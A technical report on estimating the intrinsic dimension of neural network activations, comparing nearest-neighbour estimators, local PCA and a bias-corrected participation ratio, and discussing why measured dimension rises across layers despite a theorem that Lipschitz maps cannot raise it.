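Denti and colleagues set n₂ = 2n₁. The median of the volume share is then exactly one half, so the median ratio is 2^(1/d) for every n₁. A larger n₁ makes the ratios cluster more tightly around this median. A researcher can double n₁ repeatedly and plot the estimate against the scale. Schulte and Rügamer do this for language models, using six pairs of neighbours, from the first and second to the 32nd and 64th.

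Denti and colleagues added noise to 5,000 points on a spiral curve. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99. GRIDE estimated it as 3.01 with neighbours 2 and 4, and as 1.00 with neighbours 750 and 1,500. The second GRIDE estimate matches the curve's dimension, but it is barely local because each neighbourhood contains 1,500 of the 5,000 points. Its confidence interval, 0.996 to 0.998, is based on treating all 5,000 ratios as independent. By Levina and Bickel's reasoning, there are only about three separate neighbourhoods of that size, so the interval is probably much too narrow.

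### Local PCA

Local principal component analysis computes the covariance matrix of the points in a neighbourhood and counts its large eigenvalues. It relies on a smooth manifold being almost flat at small scales. Within a radius r, the variance along the manifold is proportional to r², while the variance from its curvature is proportional to r⁴ and so shrinks faster as r decreases.

On a circle of radius 1, for example, an arc that extends 0.5 to either side of a point has a second eigenvalue that is 1.7% of the first. The method correctly counts one direction if the threshold is 5% of the largest eigenvalue, but counts two if it is 1%. Binnie and colleagues describe several other rules, such as looking for a large gap between successive eigenvalues or reaching a fixed share of the variance. According to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd*, the two main weaknesses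 of the approach are that one has to choose the size of the neighbourhood and decide which eigenvalues are dominant. The neighbourhood also needs enough points, because a point and its k neighbours span at most k directions.

| Method | Main assumptions | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel | Even density out to the k-th neighbour | k |
| TwoNN | Even density out to the second neighbour; one dimension for the dataset | Number of points |
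| GRIDE | Even density out to the n₂-th neighbour; one dimension for the dataset | n₁ and n₂ |
| Local PCA | Nearly flat neighbourhood; a clear difference between large and small eigenvalues | k or a radius |

### What the number of neighbours does

Increasing the number of neighbours k makes the estimate less noisy but extends the neighbourhood into regions where the assumptions may fail. In theory, the estimate converges if k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero, where n is the total number of points. This requires neighbourhoods to shrink while containing more points.

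The same k can correspond to very different distances. Since the expected number of neighbours within radius r is ρV·r^d, the k-th neighbour is at a distance of roughly (k/(ρV))^(1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many points, which is four times as many on a plane and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Even the nearest neighbour is therefore far away in high dimensions.

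Splitting a dataset also changes the scale. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) computes a two-neighbour estimate on batches of images and averages the results. If each batch contains a tenth of the points, typical neighbour distances grow by a factor of 10^(1/d), which is about 3.2 in two dimensions and 1.1 in twenty. Estimates for two clouds are therefore easiest to compare when both use the same number of points, k and batch size.

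In the digit example, adding one neighbour greatly changes the dimension estimate for the first 8. With its three nearest neighbours, all 8s, the Levina–Bickel formula gives 6.9, although the layer has only three units. The estimate can exceed the number of units because the formula uses only distance ratios, which contain no information about that number. Adding the fourth neighbour, a 1 twice as far away as the third, lowers the estimate to 1.3, because the number of neighbours grows very slowly with distance across the gap between the classes. The local PCA estimate instead rises from two to three, because the four 8s vary in two directions and the 1 adds a third.

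### What breaks the estimates

Differences in density between distant parts of the cloud do not bias the nearest-neighbour estimates, because the density cancels at each point separately. A steady density gradient within one neighbourhood has little effect, since the extra points on one side make up for the missing ones on the other. A density peak at the point itself lowers the estimates, because the number of points within distance r then grows more slowly than r^d, and a dip raises them. TwoNN is the least affected because it needs even density only as far as the second neighbour. In local PCA, uneven density changes the eigenvalues and can push one across the threshold.

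Edges have a similar effect to a peak. A ball that extends beyond the edge of the manifold gains too few points as it grows, and in high dimensions most points are near an edge. A disc of radius 1 has 81% of its area within 0.9 of the centre, while a 50-dimensional ball of the same radius has about 0.5% of its volume within that distance.

**Curvature.** The methods use straight-line distances, which cut across bends. On a circle, this makes the number of neighbours grow slightly too fast with distance, so the estimate is too high. On the surface of an ordinary ball, a second effect exactly cancels the first, because less area lies within a given distance along the surface than on a flat plane. On spheres of three or more dimensions, the second effect is larger and the estimate is too low. In local PCA, curvature can only add directions. Folds are worse than gentle bends because points from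 another part of the manifold become neighbours, like points on the next coil of the spring.

If a dataset contains duplicate points, r₁ is zero at those points, so log(r_k/r₁) is infinite and the Levina–Bickel estimate there is zero. One such zero has little effect on the arithmetic mean over a large dataset, but it makes the harmonic mean zero. The ratio used by TwoNN becomes infinite, or 0/0 if there are three or more copies. A zero estimate is partly justified, because a distribution that puts positive probability on a single location has pointwise dimension zero there, but it reflects the repetition rather than the shape of the rest of the cloud. Researchers can remove the copies or use GRIDE with n₁ large enough to skip them. In local PCA, copies take up places in the neighbourhood without adding directions. Duplicates are a practical problem in text data because words recur.

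Tied distances cause the opposite problem. The first 8 has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of those distances is 1 and its two-neighbour estimate is infinite.

Noise moves points off the manifold in every direction, so at distances smaller than the noise, the points fill all of those directions and the nearest-neighbour estimate rises. More data can make this worse because the neighbours move closer together. Facco and colleagues placed points on a plane with a little noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2, and larger ones gave higher values. They recommend plotting the estimate against the number of points and looking for a plateau. For handwritten 2s from MNIST, they found a plateau at 13.4 between 300 and 500 images, and using all 1,032 images gave a higher estimate. Without a plateau, there is no single dimension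 to report. In local PCA, the threshold can exclude noise if the neighbourhood is much wider than the noise.

### Invariances

Shifting, rotating or reflecting a cloud, or multiplying all activations by the same positive number, leaves every ratio of distances unchanged, so the three nearest-neighbour estimates stay the same. The local PCA estimate also stays the same, as long as its threshold is relative to the other eigenvalues.

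Many more transformations preserve the pointwise dimension itself. Schulte and Rügamer note that it is unchanged by any bi-Lipschitz map, which changes each distance by a factor between 1/L and L for some fixed L. Such a map changes log r by at most log L, which becomes negligible relative to log r as r goes to zero. Rolling up a sheet or multiplying one unit by any nonzero number therefore preserves the dimension. Scaling each vector to length 1 can lower it, since a filled disc around the origin becomes a circle. A map that only limits how far distances can stretch may also lower the dimension but cannot raise it, which restricts how a network's layers can change it.

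A transformation that preserves the pointwise dimension can still change an estimate of it. Suppose we scatter 1,000 points at random over a square, then divide one coordinate by 100,000. The pointwise dimension is still 2, but the square is now a strip whose width is about a hundredth of the typical spacing between points along its length, so TwoNN gives an estimate close to 1.

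## Tests on data whose dimension is known

Researchers test these estimators on artificial data generated with a known dimension. The tests measure how much an estimate changes when only the number of points or the amount of noise changes. A difference between two real datasets has to be larger than that change to be evidence that their dimensions differ.

### Sample size and the participation ratio

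Chun and colleagues define the true participation ratio as the value for infinitely many inputs and units. With P inputs and Q units, the usual formula gives approximately

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true

The smallest of the three numbers on the right has the most influence. If the true ratio is 50 and the layer has 4,096 units, the measured ratio is about 47 with 1,000 inputs and about 33 with 100. Someone who measured 1,000 images before an intervention and 100 after would see the measured ratio fall by 30%, even though nothing about the images or the network had changed.

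The bias comes from pairing inputs with themselves. The denominator of the ratio, tr(Σ²), is the average squared inner product over all pairs of centred inputs, including each input paired with itself. Suppose a cloud has a variance of 1 in each of 50 directions and every vector has a squared length of 50. For two different inputs, the squared inner product averages 50. For an input paired with itself, it is 50², or 2,500. A hundred inputs form 10,000 pairs, and the 100 self-pairs among them raise the average from 50 to about 75. The numerator is 2,500, so the ratio is about 33. With 1,000 inputs, only one pair in a thousand is a self-pair, and the average is about 52. The term 1/Q arises in the same way, because the denominator is also a sum over pairs of units.

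The law assumes that P, Q and the true ratio are large, that all inputs produce vectors of similar length, and that all units are about equally active overall. If lengths vary, the effective number of inputs falls from P to ψP, where ψ is the square of the mean squared length divided by the mean fourth power of the length. If half of the inputs hardly activate the layer, ψ is about one half. A hundred inputs then count as 50, and the measured ratio in the example drops to 25. Two clouds with the same number of points can therefore have different biases if vector lengths vary more in one of them.

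The measured participation ratio falls furthest below the true ratio when the true ratio is high. With 1,000 inputs and every unit recorded, it is about 2 too low for a true ratio of 50 and about 9 too low for a true ratio of 100. Once the true ratio exceeds the number of inputs, further increases barely change the measured ratio. With 100 inputs and 4,096 units, true ratios of 500 and 1,000 are measured as 82 and 89.

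### A corrected participation ratio

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out every product in which an input or a unit meets itself. Let x_iα be the activation of unit α for input i. For activations with a mean of zero, the corrected ratio is A/B, where

A = average of x_iα² · x_jβ²

B = average of x_iα · x_jα · x_iβ · x_jβ

and both averages run over different inputs (i ≠ j) and different units (α ≠ β). In practice the means are unknown, and centring without bias adds averages over three and four different inputs, so the method needs at least four. A computer can take the ordinary sums and subtract the terms with repeated indices, which for large datasets takes about as long as the usual formula.

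A and B are each correct on average, but their ratio has some remaining bias because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. This bias is usually small. To leading order, it disappears for sufficiently symmetric data, such as inputs spread evenly over a sphere when the similarity of two representations depends only on the angle between their inputs.

In the simplest test, each activation was the inner product of two random vectors with 50 coordinates, one for the input and one for the unit, plus noise. The true participation ratio is 50, but with 200 inputs and 100 units the law predicts a measured value of about 29. The corrected estimator stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes and was slightly off only for very small ones. The noise had a variance of 0.2 and the signal a variance of 50, so this hardly tested how the estimator handles noise.

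The researchers also applied the estimator to the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and the last token's 4,096 activations. Nobody knows the true ratio, so they tested whether the usual and corrected values stayed the same with fewer sentences, and only the corrected value did. Correcting only for repeated inputs worked as well as the full method. Correcting only for repeated units made no difference, because a researcher can record every unit of an artificial network.

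With a tenth of the sentences, the usual ratio was far too low in every layer. It still showed the correct rise towards the middle layers and the fall after them, but it hid smaller differences between layers. This is because, under the law, true ratios of 50 and 100 come out as about 24 and 32 with 48 sentences, so a doubling looks like an increase of a third.

### Noise in the participation ratio

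Noise raises the participation ratio, which is the opposite of the effect of small samples. If every unit has independent noise of the same variance, all eigenvalues of the covariance matrix increase by that amount. For example, if the signal in a layer of 4,096 units has a variance of 1 in each of 50 directions, adding noise with a variance of 0.005 to every unit raises the participation ratio from 50 to 98. The noise is 200 times weaker than the signal in any one of those directions, but over all units it adds about 20 to a total variance of 50.

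To remove this effect, Chun and colleagues use two recordings of the same inputs and units. They replace each square in A, x_iα², with the product of the values from the two recordings, and treat B in the same way. Noise that is independent between the recordings averages to zero in these products. Noise that the recordings share, such as a slow drift in a brain measurement, remains.

A frozen network normally produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, so a second pass adds no information, but noise can still enter when each point is an average. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of a small language model that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Five trained well and three did not. For each layer, Oskin placed many tokens into a set of contexts and averaged each token's activations over them, giving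 one point per token. Over the first five layers, the participation ratio averaged 98 to 107 in the successful models and 30 to 46 in the failed ones.

Noise could have caused this difference, because each token's activations were averaged over a limited number of contexts. The variance of a token's activations across contexts differed by a factor of 700 between the models. This variance was higher in better models, so noise would have raised their participation ratios more. To test this, Oskin split the contexts into two halves, computed the tokens' averages separately in each, and took the participation ratio of the symmetrised covariance between the halves. Noise that is independent between the halves cancels on average in this covariance. Every model's participation ratio changed by less than one unit, so noise does not explain the difference.

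Oskin notes that finite sampling lowers the ratio, most of all for models whose true ratio is high, and presents the split as a correction for both biases. By Chun and colleagues' reasoning, however, the split does not remove the sampling bias, because both halves contain the same tokens and the sum of squared eigenvalues still includes terms that pair each token with itself. A complete correction would also have to leave out those terms.

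### Noise and nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators are much more sensitive to noise because they depend on the shortest distances between points. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics Trajectories* (2026) reports a test of TwoNN on points in a five-dimensional cube placed in a 100-dimensional space. Without noise, the estimate approached 5 from below as the number of points grew. With noise of standard deviation 0.005 in every coordinate, it kept rising and reached 9.5 at 100,000 points.

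Noise matters more in larger samples, where nearest neighbours are closer together. In a rough calculation for a cube with sides of length 1, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.17 away among 1,000 points and about 0.07 away among 100,000. Noise of 0.005 in each of 100 coordinates separates two points by about 0.07, so in the larger sample it contributes about as much to the distance between neighbours as their positions in the cube do.

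The same work recovers the true dimension by fitting a curve to how the estimate changes with the number of points. At this noise level, a curve with one term for the cube's edges and one for noise gave 5.06, while a curve without the noise term gave 40. With twice as much noise, even the curve with both terms failed, giving about 6, because no range of sample sizes kept neighbours farther apart than the noise but close enough for the edges not to matter.

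*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. It tested TwoNN on 500 points on spheres of one to eight dimensions in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of 0.05, to match the conditions under which the researchers wanted to measure a network. TwoNN's estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, and it estimated the dimension of a circle, which is one-dimensional, as 18.7. The researchers had decided beforehand to distrust any method with an average error above 50%, so they drew no conclusions from their measurements of the network's dimension.

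They attribute the failure to the small sample, the curvature and the many surrounding dimensions. The noise alone could explain the result for the circle. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points in a sample of 500 are about 0.013 apart on average. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates separates two points by about 0.4, which hides the circle at the scale of the nearest neighbours. Without noise, the surrounding dimensions have little effect. When Schulte and Rügamer placed a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, the estimates barely changed.

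Chun and colleagues adapted their participation ratio to this problem by drawing a ball around each point, computing the corrected ratio from the points inside, and averaging over all balls. Each ball needs at least four points. A small enough piece of a smooth manifold is nearly flat, so its participation ratio approaches the local dimension if the points are spread evenly. They measure distance relative to the covariance of the nearest neighbours in order to favour neighbours along the manifold over those displaced by noise.

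The test data came from random Fourier features, in which each unit computes sin(w·x + b) for an input x with d coordinates, using its own random w and b. The resulting cloud of points curves through many dimensions but has only d dimensions locally. The data included added noise of standard deviation 0.3. TwoNN greatly overestimated d, and the uncorrected local participation ratio was too low because small balls contain few points. The corrected ratio approached d as the balls shrank. The comparison is not quite even, because the noise correction uses a second noisy copy of the data and TwoNN uses only one. The corrected ratio also takes longer to compute than TwoNN, because it needs the distances between all pairs of points and repeats the calculation for every radius.

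### Underestimation in high dimensions

Without noise, the common error is to underestimate the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of increasing dimension, with 20 datasets for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew sharply with the true dimension. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove it.

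If a ball of radius 1 contains 5,000 points, a smaller ball around its centre needs a radius of 0.18 in five dimensions, or 0.84 in 50, to hold one point on average. In 50 dimensions, nearly every neighbourhood therefore extends beyond the edge of the larger ball.

Many papers therefore call their estimates lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer point out that comparisons also need the bias to be consistent, so that a higher estimate goes with a higher true dimension. For some shapes, the estimate may not even be a lower bound. Binnie and colleagues drew 2,500 points from each of two six-dimensional manifolds without edges: a sphere in seven-dimensional space and the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, written as matrices with 16 entries. As k increased towards 50, the Levina–Bickel estimate became too low for the sphere and too high for the rotations. Two clouds with the same true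 dimension can therefore give different estimates at the same sample size and k.

Their wider survey tested 13 estimators on manifolds with 1 to 70 dimensions, using 625 to 5,000 points. Most worked well up to about six dimensions but less well above that. TwoNN and GRIDE were often accurate on low-dimensional manifolds with only 625 or 1,250 points, while the Levina–Bickel estimator and local PCA needed 2,500 to 5,000 points to be as accurate. No estimator was consistently accurate on the strongly curved or unevenly sampled manifolds.

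Local PCA could reach the correct dimension on almost every dataset, but only when the researchers chose its settings after seeing the correct answer. The dimension of real activations is unknown, so settings can't be chosen this way. The choice can change the result substantially. For a 12-dimensional manifold in 72 dimensions, eight different rules for counting large eigenvalues gave estimates from 11.1 to 23.3.

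### Manifolds that bend differently in different directions

Spheres and balls may be too easy a test, because a sphere curves equally in every direction. Das, Iosue and Albert (2025), in *HomID*, built a benchmark from manifolds that look the same at every point but bend by different amounts in different directions. Since density and geometry do not vary from place to place, neither can account for errors that differ between regions. The benchmark uses three families:

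- A point of a Stiefel manifold is a set of k perpendicular unit vectors in n-dimensional space. With k = 1, this is a sphere.
- A point of a Grassmann manifold is a k-dimensional subspace, such as a plane through the origin.
- A point of a flag manifold, in the version used here, divides the whole space into three mutually perpendicular subspaces.

Das and colleagues turned these objects into vectors by writing them either as matrices or as lists of determinants, which gave five datasets. They tested six estimators, including three that this report has not yet described. CorrInt compares how many pairs of points lie within each of two distances. ABID uses the angles between the directions from a point to its neighbours. DANCo combines angles and distances and calibrates them on reference data of known dimension. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the true dimension.

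| Estimator | Grassmann, matrix | Grassmann, determinants | Flag | Stiefel, matrix | Stiefel, determinants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 10 | 9 | 16 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Local PCA | 17 | 9 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Levina–Bickel | 14 | 17 | 26 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| ABID | 13 | 13 | 37 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| CorrInt | 70 | 71 | 82 | 77 | 76 | 75 |
| DANCo | 19 | 14 | 547 | 13 | 15 | 122 |

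DANCo's estimate for the flag manifold was about six and a half times the true dimension, although the method was among the best for high dimensions in Binnie and colleagues' survey. They had warned that calibration helps only if the new data resemble the reference data. They also found CorrInt accurate on sets of rotations, which are themselves Stiefel manifolds, but in Das and colleagues' tests it was off by more than 70% on every dataset. Das and colleagues set its distances using 10 and 20 neighbours, so the settings may explain part of the discrepancy.

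The tests were repeated on spheres with the same dimension and the same number of coordinates, to separate the effect of shape from that of dimension. The estimators nearly always did better on the spheres, except in comparison with the Grassmann manifold written as determinants. Stretching each coordinate of a sphere by a different random factor also made the estimates worse.

The researchers traced the problem in two methods, local PCA and ABID. Local PCA relies on a drop in eigenvalues, which became less distinct on a stretched sphere. On the Grassmann manifold written as matrices, the drop was clear but in the wrong place, so a stricter threshold would not help. ABID relies on a symmetric distribution of cosines between the directions to neighbours, and uneven bending made it lopsided. For nearest-neighbour methods, they suggest that the gap between straight-line distance and distance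 along the manifold varies with direction, which would change the set of points counted as neighbours.

They do not claim to have proved that uneven bending causes the errors. They found that simple measures of density, curvature and overall shape did not predict which datasets were difficult, and they could not explain why the determinant version of the Grassmann manifold was so much easier.

Adding noise to these datasets had little effect on most estimators until the noise's total variance was close to the squared length of the vectors. This seems to contradict TwoNN's failures on the cube and the circle, but the difference is probably due to the distance between neighbours. The experiments used at most 10,000 points, and in a manifold with many dimensions this leaves neighbours so far apart that moderate noise barely changes the distances between them.

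### Sampling rules for comparing two clouds

These tests support several rules for anyone who wants to compare two clouds:

- Use the same number of points in both, even if this means discarding some of the larger cloud. For nearest-neighbour estimates, also use the same k, and for class spreads the same number of examples per class, because a centre estimated from few points lies too close to them.
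- Correct the participation ratio for repeated inputs even when the sample sizes match. With 100 inputs and 4,096 units, true ratios of 50 and 100 come out as 33 and 49. Equal samples keep them in the right order but make the difference look much smaller.
- Plot each measure against the number of points. If the two curves cross, or are still moving apart at the largest sample, a comparison at one size is not enough.
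- Draw several random subsamples and report how much the results vary. Small samples are less stable than one might expect: on a ten-dimensional sphere, Binnie and colleagues found that the variance of a typical estimator was 15 times as high with 625 points as with 5,000, rather than eight times.
- Draw the subsamples without replacement. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws with replacement, creates duplicates, which distort nearest-neighbour estimates. It also roughly doubles the number of self-pairs in the participation ratio, so 100 inputs are as biased as 50.
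- Compare the noise with the distance between nearest neighbours, not with the size of the whole cloud. If the points are averages, split the underlying data and compare the halves.
- Test the estimator on artificial data with the same number of points and units, a similar dimension and similar noise. Include a shape other than a ball or sphere, and decide in advance how large an error is acceptable.

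## Why measured dimension rises where true dimension cannot

Much of the interest in the local dimension of neural networks comes from the finding that a dataset's estimated dimension usually rises in the early layers of a trained network and falls in the later ones. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found this pattern in 14 image classifiers of very different depths. They took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied TwoNN to one category at a time. In most networks, the estimate peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers, then fell to around ten at the output.

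The pattern depends on training. In a network with random weights, the estimate was low and nearly the same at every layer. In a small network that had to memorise randomly shuffled digit labels, the estimates rose in the second half instead of falling. Across the 14 networks, the estimate in the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 to 25, and its correlation with the error rate on new images was 0.94. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well when they compress their data onto curved, low-dimensional manifolds.

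### The peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024): OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each model has about seven billion parameters and 32 layers of 4,096 units. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and represented each passage by its last token's vector. They applied GRIDE to groups of 10,000 passages, choosing a k at which the estimate levelled off, usually near 32. Halving or doubling k barely changed the curves.

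In four models the estimates were high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, and in OPT from layer 17 to 23. Cheng and colleagues interpret this stretch as a phase of abstraction, in which the model moves from the words of a passage to its grammar and meaning. They offer several kinds of evidence:

- When they shuffled all the tokens in a collection, the estimates stayed low in every layer. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each word, so a difference in lexical diversity is an unlikely cause. They did choose k separately for ordinary and shuffled text, and the two values differed in 12 of 15 cases, by up to a factor of four.
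- In Pythia, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, the peak grew as training went on.
- They trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. Around the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length or the words in it. They reached their best or nearly their best accuracy at detecting swapped words, reversed clauses and words that did not fit. Linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there.
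- Passages that were nearest neighbours at the peak had often been far apart at the input, but different models agreed closely about which passages were neighbours at their peaks.
- Models with an earlier peak predicted the next token better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average prediction error was 0.65 over 15 pairs of model and text collection. These are only five models counted three times each, so the evidence is weaker than 15 independent points would be.

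The classifiers mostly stayed accurate in layers after the peak, where the estimated dimension was lower. A layer can therefore hold this information without having a high dimension, and the peak may only mark where in the network the information becomes available. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or constrain their dimension to find out whether the link is causal.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar peak when they gave multiple-choice questions to their 28 models. The peak was clearest in the output that each layer's feed-forward block adds to the token's vector. In most models, it came at or just before the first layer whose activations, when decoded into words, strongly favored one answer.

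### Lipschitz maps and the theorem

Schulte and Rügamer object that the true dimension cannot rise in this way. Their argument concerns Lipschitz maps. A map f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for all points x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

A Lipschitz map never stretches a distance by more than a fixed factor L. Doubling every activation has L = 2. Replacing negative activations with zero, as many networks do, has L = 1. The square root is not Lipschitz near zero. It maps 0.0001 to 0.01, which is a hundred times as far from zero, and the factor grows without limit for smaller numbers. Continuity alone would not be enough to keep dimension from rising, because a space-filling curve maps a line segment continuously onto a whole square.

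Convolutions, pooling, skip connections and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz maps. Normalisation layers, which rescale a vector by its size, are Lipschitz because they add a small constant before dividing. With a typical constant of 0.00001 under the square root, they can stretch distances near zero by a factor of about 300.

The theorem states that the pointwise dimension at f(x) is at most the pointwise dimension at x, for almost every x. To prove it, take a ball of radius r around x. All of its points land within Lr of f(x). If μ is the distribution of the inputs and ν that of the outputs, the output ball has at least as much probability as the input ball:

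ν(B(f(x), Lr)) ≥ μ(B(x, r))

Now take logarithms and divide both sides by log(Lr). This is negative once r is small enough, so the inequality reverses:

log ν(B(f(x), Lr)) / log(Lr) ≤ log μ(B(x, r)) / (log L + log r)

As r goes to zero, log L becomes negligible next to log r, so the left side approaches the dimension at f(x) and the right side approaches the dimension at x. The true dimension can therefore stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but it cannot rise.

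The result also holds for a union of separate manifolds, since the proof involves only the neighbourhood of one point. Lipschitz maps also cannot raise the Hausdorff dimension of the union. Schulte and Rügamer confirmed that the estimates still rise for individual ImageNet categories, so mixing classes does not explain the pattern. The known underestimation of high dimensions does not explain it either, if that underestimation is consistent. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

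### Attention and the last token

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use self-attention, in which each token's vector receives a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens' vectors. The larger the vectors are, the more a small change in them can alter the weights, so no single L works for all inputs. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this exception but note that self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs.

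Llama, Mistral and Pythia meet that condition because they normalise the vectors before each attention step, which limits their length. The same applies to the feed-forward blocks of Llama and Mistral, which multiply pairs of activations. This multiplication is also not Lipschitz for unbounded inputs, although Schulte and Rügamer do not list it as an exception.

Measuring only the last token creates a more serious gap between the theorem and the measurements. The theorem applies to a layer's whole state, which includes the vectors of all tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with vectors (a, 0) and (0, b), where a and b vary independently. If a layer adds the first vector to the second, the last token's vector becomes (a, b), and its dimension rises from one to two. The whole state had dimension two all along, so the theorem still holds, but it does not rule out a rise in the last token's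 dimension from one layer to the next. The same is true of vision transformers when researchers measure one summary vector per image. In convolutional networks such as those of Ansuini and colleagues, the measurements cover the full layer, so the theorem applies directly.

### Text inputs have dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer give a second argument that does not depend on the Lipschitz property. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so one could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt produces one vector per token at each layer, so the set of possible vectors is also countable. Any probability distribution over a countable set must put positive probability on individual points. If a point has probability c, every ball around it, however small, has probability at least c. The ratio log μ(B(x, r)) / log r is then at most log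 c / log r, which goes to zero as r shrinks, so the true dimension is zero at every layer.

This closes the last-token gap but also makes the true dimension useless for comparing layers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^102 different 20-token passages. A sample of 10,000 passages contains no information about the tiny distances at which the full set would look like separate points.

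Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the result to images, arguing that light varies continuously and that the rounding of pixel values is only a technical limitation. But stored images of a given size are also finite in number. Treating them as a continuous manifold means ignoring distances below some scale, and one could treat text the same way.

Only some finite sets have a meaningful dimension over a range of scales. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, studied small networks that learn addition modulo a prime, in which counting returns to zero on reaching the prime. In the exact solution, the vectors for the numbers are so symmetrical that every point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, and TwoNN gives no estimate. Adding random noise of size ε moves the ratio of the two distances away from 1 by an amount roughly proportional to ε, so the estimate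 is roughly proportional to 1/ε. The estimate followed this rule over a thirtyfold range without levelling off. Under the same treatment, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) gave a stable estimate near 2.

### What moves the estimates

The curves are so similar across so many networks that they must still reflect something. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and compared the GRIDE estimates with five other quantities. The table leaves out the last layer, where a final normalisation changes the vectors abruptly.

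| Quantity | Behaviour across layers | Can it explain the rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to neighbours | Grow; in early layers, near and far neighbours by similar amounts | Yes, by arithmetic |
| Length of the vectors | Grows much as the distances do | Not by itself |
| Cosine similarity between passages | Nearly constant, about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia | No |
| Number of units | Constant at 4,096 | No |
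| Spectral entropy | Rises and falls like the estimates | Possibly |

The estimators use only ratios of distances, so growing distances matter only if the ratios change. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, doubling both distances leaves the ratio at 1.2. Adding 1 to both lowers the ratio to 1.1 and raises the two-neighbour estimate for that point, 1/log(r₂/r₁), from 5.5 to 10.5. The early layers resemble the second case, in that the ratios fall and the estimates rise. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grow slightly faster than those to near ones, so the ratios rise and the estimates fall. This describes how the estimate rises, but not why the distances change.

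Longer vectors alone cannot raise the measured dimension, because scaling all vectors equally leaves every ratio unchanged. Schulte and Rügamer found that vectors tended to get shorter through the layers of four convolutional networks, even though the estimated dimension rose and fell.

Cosine similarity was tested because vectors for different passages might become nearly perpendicular as they absorb more context, which would move them farther apart. The number of units was tested because distances become more alike in high-dimensional spaces. Comparisons between models also count against the number of units as the main cause. The six small models in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* had nearly the same peak, although the widest had more than twice as many units per layer as the narrowest.

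Spectral entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank, so it is high when many directions share the variance evenly. Its curve closely resembled the dimension curve in the three language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest treating the local estimates as a sign of how variance is spread across linear directions.

The evidence for this is a resemblance between curves, many of which have a single hump. Ansuini and colleagues had already shown that the spectrum alone does not determine the local estimate. They generated Gaussian points with the same covariance matrix as the last hidden layer of the network VGG-16, and therefore the same spectral entropy. TwoNN gave a stable estimate of about 18 for the real representations, but its estimate for the Gaussian points was far higher and kept rising as they added points.

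### A thin rectangle

The curves can be consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns the limit at zero radius, while every estimate uses neighbours at some finite distance. A Lipschitz map can enlarge variation that was previously too small for the estimator to detect, and so raise the estimate.

In the earlier example, a square shrank to a strip 0.00001 wide. With 1,000 random points, TwoNN gives a value close to 1 for this strip, although its pointwise dimension is 2. If a layer then multiplies the short coordinate by 100,000, the points fill a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 100,000, and the pointwise dimension has not changed.

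The measured rise does not contradict the proof, which requires Lr to be less than 1 and therefore, here, a radius below 0.00001. Neighbouring points are typically about 0.001 apart along the rectangle's length, and at that radius Lr is 100, so the inequality about dimensions does not apply. Detecting the second direction before the layer is applied would require neighbours much closer together than the rectangle's width. With about 2.5 million points, the nearest neighbour would be a tenth of the width away, and the measured rise would largely disappear. In a cloud with dozens of dimensions, the number of points needed would usually be too large to collect.

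Plotting the estimate against k does not solve the problem. With 1,000 points, the rectangle's plot has a clear plateau at 1, because the rectangle behaves like a line at distances between its width and its length. A plateau therefore establishes the dimension only over a range of scales, not in the limit.

Schulte and Rügamer propose to test future estimators by checking that their estimates never increase across Lipschitz layers. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can pass this test in general. A thousand points from the thin rectangle are practically indistinguishable from a thousand points on a line, so any estimator that correctly gives 1 for a line and 2 for a square will show an increase in this example.

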